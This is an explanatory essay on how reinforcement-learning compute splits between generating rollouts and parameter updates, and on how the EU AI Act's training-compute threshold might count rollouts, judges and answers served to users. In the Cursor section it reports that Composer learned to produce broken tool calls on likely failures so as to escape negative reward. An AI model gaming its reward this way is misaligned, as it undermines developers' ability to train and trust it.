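| Qwen3-235B, thinking version, H200 (smaller run) | 64 | 32 | 67% | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version, GB300 (later stages) | 24 | 48 | 33% | 30–60% | 42–56% |

In the GB300 run, generation was the bottleneck even though the trainer had two thirds of the chips. A pool's share of the chips shows how the developer divided the hardware, and it can differ widely from the pool's share of the work. All four trainers spent much of their time waiting, so the pools were poorly balanced. A developer who balanced them better would probably move chips from updates to generation.

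### Other forward passes

The sums so far leave out several computations that run the model, or another model, without changing any parameters. Many versions of GRPO and PPO discourage the model in training from drifting too far from a frozen copy, called the reference model. To measure the drift, the system runs each rollout through the copy. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero and replaced the copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla count a reference pass as 2N FLOP per token and the update as 6N in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

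A second extra pass occurs when the trainer recalculates the probability of each token with its own software, as in *INTELLECT-2*. This also costs 2N per token. Adding both passes to the invented run gives the following:

| Computation | All rollouts kept | One in ten kept |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Reference model | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Recalculated probabilities | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² |
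| Updates | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Generation's share | 17% | 67% |
| Share of everything except updates | 50% | 80% |

The extra passes lower generation's share but raise the share of inference as a whole. Because they run over finished rollouts, each pass over the full set would take about 112,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, a quarter of what generation takes for the same number of operations.

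Refreshing the parameters in the middle of a rollout also adds to the compute used for generation. Beam's generation hardware reprocessed the conversation so far at the first new turn after each refresh. If the parameters change after one third and again after two thirds of a rollout, the reprocessing covers 1/3 + 2/3 of its length, which amounts to one more full forward pass. Generation then takes 4N per token instead of 2N, and its share of the compute when every rollout is kept rises from 25% to 40%. In the Beam run, tokens were on average five versions old by the time the trainer used them, so long rollouts must have been reprocessed repeatedly.

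The compute needed for scoring varies most. A program that checks answers needs almost none. A reward model also takes little time, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls it negligible within a training step. But a judge much larger than the model in training can take up as much hardware as everything else. *DeepTrans* (2025) trained a translation model on 16 H20s, eight of which were used only to run DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the scoring was done by a frozen model about the same size as the one in training. It used a third of the chips in four of the five setups and half in the other.

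The share of chips reserved for a judge can also overstate how much compute it uses. Gao and colleagues set aside four of 32 H800s, an eighth of the hardware, for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Average utilisation on those chips was 7.4%, so the judge used less than 1% of the cluster's capacity.

The judge usually has to score a rollout before the system can decide whether to keep it, so discarding rollouts doesn't save this compute. If a judge of the same size as the model processed every rollout in the invented run, it would add 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to each column of the table. Inference would then make up 57% of the total with all rollouts kept and 88% with one in ten kept. Reflection limited the compute its judge used for software and terminal tasks by running it only on rollouts that had already passed an automatic test, and by giving it only the final change to the code.

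Some training methods replace the score with a forward pass through a teacher model. Reflection trained two specialised versions of Beam and then merged their skills into a third. The third model generated 4,096 rollouts per step, and one of the two specialists provided the target probabilities for every token. If the teacher is as large as the student, generation uses 2N, the teacher's forward pass 2N and the update 6N, so 40% of the FLOP are inference.

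### AlphaGo Zero

Generation can take up much closer to 100% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned in 2017 entirely from games against itself. Before each move it ran a tree search, in which a neural network evaluated many possible continuations. The search produced better moves than the network alone, and the network was then trained to predict them.

According to Erben and colleagues, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took about 1 × 10¹¹. Generation therefore used 540 times as much compute as training, or 99.8% of the total.

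The ratio differs so much from that of language models because AlphaGo Zero searched before each move. Generating one move took the equivalent of about 1,600 forward passes, compared with an assumed three for training on a position. A language model needs only one forward pass per token, but its ratio gets closer to AlphaGo Zero's when the developer has it write many attempts and trains on only a few. Training on one rollout in 1,600 would give generation the same 99.8% share of compute.

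Rollouts from current language models are far below this ratio in FLOP, but AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning itself does not limit the share of compute that goes to generation. The better a developer's method for turning extra inference into good training examples, the more reason the developer has to use compute for generation.

### DeepSeek-R1's published chip-hours

All of these shares cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, so how much they matter for a model's total training compute depends on how large that stage is compared with pre-training.

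DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case among the early reasoning models, and outside estimates of its compute turned out to be too high. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its compute went to post-training, meaning everything after pre-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at one fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, in a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind. (The two figures have different denominators. One fifth of pre-training is about 17% of the total.)

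DeepSeek later published the chip time. All figures are for H800s:

| Stage | Chips and duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | about 101,000 |
| Training of R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | about 41,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | | about 5,000 |
| Total | | about 147,000 |

Full training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.788 million H800 hours, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from DeepSeek's paper. The stages in the table therefore account for about 5% of the total chip time for the base model and those stages combined. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.6% as much chip time as the base model.

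The estimates still seem very unlikely to be right, even though they refer to FLOP and the published figures to chip-hours. For R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to reach one fifth of the base model's FLOP in 3.6% of its chip time, the chips would have had to do about 5.5 times as much computation per hour as in the base model's training. Chips do less computation per hour during generation, so the true share of FLOP was probably below 3.6%. The published hours may leave out failed runs and experiments, but the estimates were also of the compute behind the model.

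The published hours also don't separate generation from updates, but the approximations allow a rough estimate. R1-Zero trained on every answer once and used a reference model, so generation took about 2N FLOP per token, the reference model 2N and the update 6N. Generation was therefore roughly 20% of the FLOP in its reinforcement learning, and less than 1% of the FLOP for the whole model. It probably took well over 20% of the stage's chip time, because answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 in the last part of the run.

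Some developers still use very little compute for reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for it, which is 1.4% of the total of about 53,000 for the released model. The share would be even smaller if the total included the pre-training of the base model that the developers started from.

### Beam, a large run from 2026

Beam is at the other end of the range. It has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. Reflection pre-trained it on 6,144 GB300s in just under four weeks. Reinforcement learning then ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, with up to 8,576 for inference and 1,920 for updates. Inference therefore had 82% of the hardware, or about 4.5 chips for every update chip.

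If both stages took four weeks and ran at their largest configuration throughout, reinforcement learning used about 7.1 million chip-hours and pre-training about 4.1 million. Inference would then account for 5.8 million of the 11.2 million total, or just over half. This estimate is rough because the pools were not always at their largest and the total leaves out the shorter stages in between. Even so, most of the chips used to produce this model in that period may never have computed a gradient during reinforcement learning.

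Beam looks much more like a conventional model when compute is counted in FLOP. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6N rule. Reflection reports more than 80 million reinforcement learning rollouts in its production jobs, and more than 100 million counting trial runs and the merging stage. If there were 80 million rollouts and all were kept, each 10,000 tokens of average rollout length would add about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.5% of pre-training. The average rollout would need to be about 220,000 tokens long for reinforcement learning to use as much compute as pre-training.

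The median rollout finished in about 12 minutes, so an average that high would be surprising, although a few rollouts ran for more than six hours and the reprocessing after each refresh takes additional compute. Reinforcement learning most likely took more chip time than pre-training but fewer operations. A regulator who counts FLOP and an inspector who counts busy chips could therefore disagree about which stage was larger.

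Reflection also found that the model's scores kept improving until the end of the run. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of training. The training tasks also became harder during that period, so the gain doesn't come from more compute alone. Still, the lack of a plateau gives developers a reason to make the next run longer.

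### What closed developers disclose

Generation's share of compute is harder to estimate for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only DeepSeek, among companies with reasoning models, had shared details of how it divided its compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

The figures for closed models are therefore outside estimates. Epoch AI judged that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though it wasn't certain that o1 was based on GPT-4o. OpenAI said that reasoning training for o3 used ten times more compute, but it hasn't disclosed either of the amounts it was comparing. If the comparison is with o1, the two figures together imply only that o3's reasoning training took less compute than GPT-4o's pre-training, which leaves a very wide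 range.

Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold per year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up within about seven months. Its growth then has to slow, since a stage that takes most of the budget can't grow much faster than the budget itself. It is therefore plausible that reinforcement learning is now a large part of total compute at the biggest developers, but the estimate doesn't split it between generation and updates for any of their models.

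## When answers given to users become training data

Every rollout described so far came from a run that a developer started to train a model. Developers can also train on the answers their products give users. A chip computing one of these answers is serving a customer, but the answer may be used in a training update an hour later, a year later or never. Nobody can tell which from the computation, because it depends on what the user does with the answer and what the developer later decides.

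### Cursor's two loops

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, trains two of its models on live use. The older loop trains Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The loop has five steps:

1. The current checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) processes the user's code and either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
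2. The user accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or rejects it.
3. Cursor's software converts that reaction into a reward.
4. The trainer computes an update from many suggestions and their rewards, using the policy gradient.
5. Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and users' reactions to it supply the next batch.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if Tab shows nothing. With p for the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

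0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show the first and withhold the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

Deployment is part of the training method here, because the policy gradient needs answers from the current parameters. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new model to users to get those answers. Jain says that deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At an even rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, though Jain doesn't report how many are used in an update. When Tab shows no suggestion, the simplified reward is zero, so the request contributes nothing to the gradient unless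 the trainer subtracts a baseline.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the suggestions the model no longer made were ones they would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. Composer's training can explore several attempts at the same query from the same starting state, according to a write-up of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2025). A simulation can reproduce the computer well, but it reproduces the person giving the instructions poorly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say this is why "using real inference tokens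 for training" is attractive.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so all or almost all of the data comes from the version being trained.

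The measured effects are modest. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures.

When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call (a tool call is a request to read a file or run a command). Discarded examples never earned a negative reward, so Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Answers with broken calls, which had previously only gone to users, now also became training data. The fix changed only a data filter, and the chips computed the answers the same way as before.

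Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return less often as agents take on longer tasks in the background, so it will probably take longer to determine whether an answer counts as training or inference.

### Immediate, delayed and indirect reuse

Cursor's loops take the immediate route from answer to update, using the user's reaction as the reward for that answer within hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a shorter path. It serves a model to personal agents on users' own devices, and it judges and trains on earlier answers while the model handles the next request. A judge model scores each answer based on the user's next message, counting a repeated question, for example, as dissatisfaction. The judge votes several times, and the majority sets the reward at +1, −1 or 0. If the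 message contains a correction, the judge condenses it into a hint. The system then runs the model again with the hint in its prompt, and trains the model without the hint towards the resulting probabilities.

The software in *OpenClaw-RL* labels every request as either a main-line turn, which can become a training sample, or a side turn, which can't. Side turns include auxiliary queries and the agent's memory housekeeping. The model runs the same way for both, so only the label distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues tested personalisation on simulated users, and the model adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions. This result makes the design plausible but is only weak evidence of how it would do with real customers.

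Learning from live feedback can also remove the need to generate separate samples for training. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose earlier version was trained with a reward model. The developers had the resources to generate fresh training samples for only 1% of users. Once the system was fully deployed, they could learn from reactions to recommendations that users were already seeing. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.610%, slightly more than the 0.537% gain with the reward model. Combining the two signals raised watch time by only 0.118%.

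Updating a model quickly may also reduce the amount of feedback it needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated Google's Gemma models as people's choices between answers came in. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the models matched the performance of one trained offline on 200,000. The method also seeks out informative comparisons, so fast updates alone don't explain the tenfold reduction. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly for this kind of training, on the grounds that wider deployment supplies a richer training signal.

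Answers can become training data after a delay, through logs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Between versions, it logged millions of conversations and removed those that failed privacy and safety checks. It then thinned out near-duplicates and adjusted the mix, for example by limiting any one character to 3% of the sample.

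Most answers in those logs are dropped at the sampling stage. Some become part of a conversation history for which newer models write new replies, and the replies that a reward model scores highest enter the training set. Others go to human annotators, who rank or rewrite them. Meta also used people's reactions to train small models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. It kept another sample for evaluation only. So even when a conversation contributes to training, the new model may not learn to produce the answer the user saw.

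Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which Meta had optimised too hard against the reward model. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% of internal prompts, and in live use the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. A reward model built from old logs is only reliable near the data it was trained on, so developers have a reason to keep collecting new conversations.

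The indirect route uses one model's answers to train another. Meta also did this, using answers from 405-billion-parameter models it developed but never deployed to train the 70-billion-parameter model that served users. *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026) recommends training a separate expert model for each skill and then training a single model to imitate them, which is called distillation. A customer could likewise buy answers from an AI company and train a model on them. The company's chips would then have generated training data for someone else, possibly without the company knowing.

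Many products probably don't feed back into training this smoothly. Brown, who works at the training company Prime Intellect, says getting a useful signal from real-world use is an unsolved engineering and research problem. User reactions can also help a company choose between models without being used to train them. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant's edit suggestions, tries the most promising on a small percentage of live requests, and uses the acceptance rates to help choose which one to release.

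### Ord's two kinds of inference scaling

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes two uses for additional inference compute in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). In inference-at-deployment, a company spends more compute on answering a user's request. In inference-during-training, a developer spends more compute on a task to get better results and then trains a model on them.

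Ord's main example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose network learned to predict the results of its own search. The first network, M₀, played 25,000 games against itself using the search. Training on those games produced a new network, M₁, which was better than M₀ even without searching. M₁ plus search was better still and provided the training data for M₂. Ord estimates that the program went through about 1,160 such rounds.

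The final network had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185. Distillation therefore captured much of what the search had found but left a gap of more than 2,000 points.

A language model could in principle follow the same procedure. The developer would let it reason at length, train a new version to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Ord is unsure whether this would work, because progress might stop after a few rounds or each round might require a larger model. Ord also notes that no lab is yet known to have used the method successfully on language models.

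The two kinds of scaling have nearly opposite consequences for governance because the developer pays for them at different times. Extra inference at deployment costs money on every use. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so a powerful new model has less immediate impact. Stolen weights are also worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. But a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for the capability that inference adds. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of Ord's argument, counts each order of magnitude of extra inference as worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP.

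The extra inference compute is used only once, during training, and the distilled model can need little compute to run. Ord expects the extra compute to count towards the EU's threshold, but the resulting duties apply only when a company puts the model on the market. A developer could substantially improve its best model in-house without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them.

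In the February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference-at-deployment could break governance by compute thresholds. By October, Ord had softened this, writing only that it complicates the thresholds, because models with the most training compute also benefit from longer reasoning and will probably remain the most capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar view emerging in the literature, that thresholds can serve as a first filter but are not enough on their own.

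The product loop falls on both sides of Ord's distinction. Generating a Composer answer is inference at deployment, and the answer becomes part of training if Cursor uses it in the next update. The consequences match neither category. Improvements reach the public within hours, so a hidden model is less of a worry, but a safety test of one checkpoint may be out of date the same day.

People disagree about which kind contributes more to progress. In a later post, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord separated the two effects of reinforcement learning on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Training raised the model's score by 6 percentage points at the same answer length. It also taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the gain, and users pay for it every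 time they run the model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that larger tasks naturally take more compute. It counts a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If a model moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times the compute, the gain doesn't count. This is a good objection to measures based on task length, but it has less force against the MATH figures, where the problems stayed the same and the reasoning got longer.

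Neither side of this dispute measures how much compute goes to training and how much to deployment. Forethought says that deployment apparently uses more compute than training for most commercial frontier systems. The two uses also overlap, because an answer that takes a lot of compute and that a customer pays for today can become a training example for a model that gives the same answer with less compute next year.

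### Three definitions of training

One could define training by the operation (does this computation change any parameters?), by its purpose at the time, or by the eventual use of its output. The definitions agree on updates but often disagree on generation:

| Generated answer | By operation | By purpose at the time | By eventual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout in a training run that the trainer discards | Inference | Training | Inference |
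| Tab suggestion that enters an update | Inference | Both | Training |
| Tab suggestion that never enters an update | Inference | Both | Inference |
| Chat log that a developer first decides to use a year later | Inference | Inference | Inference for a year, then training |
| Answer from Meta's 405B model that trains the 70B model | Inference | Training | Training |
| Copilot suggestion in a test of candidate models | Inference | Serving and evaluation | Inference |

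Only the definition by operation lets us classify a computation as training or not while it is running. It can do so because it excludes all generation from training, even rollouts produced only to train the model. Under this definition, only 0.2% of AlphaGo Zero's compute was training.

A test based on purpose works well for dedicated training runs, where it also covers the rollouts that the trainer discards. It works badly for Cursor's Tab, because the suggestions help programmers write code and Cursor also needs them as samples for the next update. Somebody would have to decide whether a secondary purpose is enough to count as training. The developer also controls the evidence of purpose, which consists of plans and software settings. Even the labels in *OpenClaw-RL* only record that a turn may become training data. The test also misses old logs that a developer later decides to train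 on.

Classifying computation by its eventual use comes closest to capturing what the developer gains from an answer, but nobody can do this while the chip is running. The total counted as training compute can also rise long after the computation is over, whenever a developer goes back to old logs to train on them.

The choice can change the count considerably. Suppose a product's model has 100 billion parameters and processes 10 billion tokens for users between checkpoints, and the developer trains once on 2 billion of those tokens. Serving takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the update takes 1.2 × 10²¹. Counting by operation includes only the update. Counting by eventual use adds a fifth of the serving, because a fifth of the tokens were used for training, and gives 1.6 × 10²¹. Counting by purpose gives 3.2 × 10²¹ if collecting data is enough to make all the serving count as training. With a new checkpoint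 every five hours, the three totals after a year are about 2.1, 2.8 and 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting by eventual use also requires a record of which updates each answer influenced, and a decision about how indirect an influence can be and still count. In Meta's pipeline, a user's reaction to an answer can train a model that predicts reactions. That model's scores help select new answers from other models, and those answers then train the next chat model. If every such step counts, the compute used to generate an answer that someone posts on the web could be added to the training compute of any company that later scrapes the page.

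## What compute-threshold laws count as training

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it identifies mainly by a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which makes it a "model with systemic risk".

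The company then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

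A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than expected from its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A model's status can therefore change, but the count still determines which companies have to come forward and supply evidence.

Article 51(2) refers only to computation used for training, and Recital 111 describes what that includes. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but aren't binding by themselves.) The total covers whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model, so some inference already counts as training.

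### The Commission's two definitions

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. Paragraphs 118 to 125, in an annex, cover which compute to count.

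Paragraph 118 defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model.

The narrower definition matters for two lower thresholds. Normally, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

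Suppose a company takes an open model trained with enough compute to qualify, 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and modifies it with the hypothetical reinforcement-learning run described earlier, training on one rollout in ten. The updates take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 10% of the original compute. With generation included, the modification takes 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 42%. The company stays below the one-third threshold only if generating rollouts doesn't contribute "directly" to updates. The Commission discusses generated data only under the cumulative definition, which suggests that the narrower definition excludes generation, although one could argue that generation contributes directly because the policy gradient is an average over rollouts.

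Companies should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities toward the cumulative total. Under paragraph 120, this includes the forward passes that generated synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10.

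Paragraph 122 lists compute that companies can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions (the models that predict a baseline in PPO)
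- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

Recomputation brings an update to about 8N FLOP per token, but under the last item only 6N count. The exemption probably doesn't cover the similar reprocessing that follows a parameter refresh in the middle of a rollout, because the purpose of that work is to bring the rollout up to date with the new parameters, not to save memory.

The exclusion for value functions affects the choice between algorithms. Training PPO's baseline model is exempt, but GRPO replaces that model with additional rollouts, whose compute counts if rollouts count. Two developers could therefore solve the same statistical problem with the same amount of compute and report different totals.

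Companies can use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions, and a notification should give the compute to two significant figures. Every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so using 8-bit numbers for generation doesn't reduce the total.

### Revisions since July 2025

On 1 May 2026, the latest version of the guidelines on the Commission's page was the original of 18 July 2025. In a note from the end of July 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which could be a typing error for 2025 or a sign of a new version.

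The Commission may change the threshold first, since the Act allows it to do so without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. But the Commission hadn't committed to an update by April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. A higher threshold would reduce how many companies have to notify the Commission, but it wouldn't clarify which compute counts toward it.

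### Whether rollouts are synthetic data

The annex never names reinforcement learning, so counting rollouts under the paragraph on synthetic data is an interpretation.

There is a good case for counting rollouts as synthetic data. A rollout is text that a model produced and that a trainer uses to change the model's parameters, which is what synthetic data ordinarily means. The Commission's reason for counting discarded samples also applies, because in GRPO even a failed attempt helps determine the update. That reason applies less well when every rollout in a group passes, because those rollouts don't change the model. Still, the developer has to generate them to find out which problems the model can still learn from.

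Consistency is also a reason to count the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a developer generates answers first and then trains on the correct ones, is almost identical to the Commission's example with 100 samples. A reinforcement-learning run can generate the same number of answers with the same forward passes and for the same purpose. If only the first method's generation counted, a developer could report less compute by generating the answers during training instead of beforehand.

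The argument against counting rollouts as synthetic data starts with the term, which people often use for a dataset that someone makes, stores and may share. The Commission's distinction between public and private data makes sense for such a dataset, but little sense for rollouts that a trainer uses once, minutes after a model generated them. The Commission also clearly had reinforcement learning in mind, because it mentions value functions and reward models, yet it doesn't mention rollouts. Neither of its suggested formulas has a separate term for generation.

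The exclusion for reward models also supports the opposite conclusion, because companies would have little need for an exemption for training a reward model if the rest of the reinforcement learning loop didn't count toward the threshold.

Counting rollouts is the better reading, mainly because it rests on the general rule and not on the words "synthetic data". That rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Commission says it can't give a complete list because methods change too fast. Rollouts contribute to capabilities and fit none of the listed exclusions, so a company that left them out would have to explain why the rule doesn't apply. An explicit rule would still be better than this inference, and the JRC study by Erben and colleagues proposes a test that could provide one.

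### Judges, evaluations and answers to users

Even if rollouts count, it is unclear whether several related computations do. The exclusion for auxiliary models covers training a reward model, but not running it. A judge doesn't generate any of the text that the model trains on, so its forward passes aren't obviously "used to generate the data", but its scores determine every update. The rules on distillation suggest an answer by analogy. They exempt the training of the parent model, but count its forward passes if it then generates private training data. By the same logic, a company would exclude the compute used to train a judge and include the compute used to run it. Running a judge can take a large share of the compute, since the judge in *DeepTrans* occupied half of the chips.

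Reference-model forward passes and recalculated token probabilities are easier to classify. Both feed into the update formula, so they probably count as training even under the narrower definition.

Evaluations are exempt from the compute total only if they are "purely diagnostic". Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint on 10,000 programming problems and later trains on the solutions that worked. The test's compute was exempt at first, but the exemption no longer fits once the solutions are used in an update, because that compute has then contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission doesn't describe how to correct the total in such a case. It does expect a company below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, so the total can rise late in that life.

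The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is also unclear. Suppose a run collapses at step 300 and the developer restarts it from the checkpoint at step 200. The rollouts from the lost hundred steps could be classed as discarded data, which counts, or as part of a failed experiment, which doesn't. The exemption seems to fit better, because none of those updates survive in the final parameters and the developer mostly learns that the settings were wrong. That argument weakens if the developer puts some of the lost rollouts back into the training data.

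Answers that are served to users and then used for training are the hardest case. Updates to a deployed model probably count, because the Commission treats any later development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. But Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", which could exclude a product loop like Cursor's.

The forward passes that produced the users' answers are harder to classify. If the developer trains on the answers, they meet paragraph 120's requirement of being private text written by a model. But the reason for counting discarded samples applies less well here. In the Commission's example, the developer generates 100 samples to find 10 good ones, whereas a company that serves 100 customers and trains on 10 of the answers would have generated the other 90 anyway.

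The choice of what to count can decide whether a model passes the threshold. In a year, the product loop in the earlier example added 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the updates are counted, 2.8 × 10²⁴ if the answers used in them are also counted, and 5.6 × 10²⁴ if all answers served are counted. If developing the model had taken 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before release, the three totals after a year would be 9.1 × 10²⁴, 9.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵, and only the last would be above the threshold.

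Public data raises a smaller problem. The Commission exempts it because a company may be unable to tell which text on the web was generated. But the exemption covers any publicly accessible data, regardless of who generated it. Two models trained on identical answers can therefore have different compute totals if one developer published the answers and the other kept them private.

### A run close to the threshold

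In the hypothetical run, a model with 100 billion parameters generates 160 million rollouts, and the developer trains on a tenth of them. Suppose pre-training took 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each row of the table adds one more item to the compute total.

| Item added | Running total in FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Updates on a tenth of the rollouts | 9.95 × 10²⁴ | No |
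| Generating that tenth | 9.96 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Running a judge as large as the model on every rollout | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The model passes the threshold only because the compute spent on discarded rollouts counts. If the developer had trained on every rollout, the updates alone would have brought the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would have passed whether or not generation counted.

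However, generation adds only 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the permitted error of 30% is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost nineteen times as much. A company that reports 9.95 × 10²⁴ is within the margin if the true figure is between about 7.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.29 × 10²⁵. Rounded to two significant figures, the total is 1.0 × 10²⁵ with generation and 9.9 × 10²⁴ without it.

Taken literally, the 30% margin may allow a company to leave generation out, since any method is acceptable if the result is accurate enough, and an estimate that omits 1.6% of the total is. But the Commission introduced the margin because compute is hard to measure precisely, especially before training has finished. That reason doesn't apply to a company that knows how much compute its rollouts took and knows that they would put it over the threshold. The Act itself sets the threshold at 10²⁵ with no margin, and the guidelines that add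 the 30% don't bind the Court.

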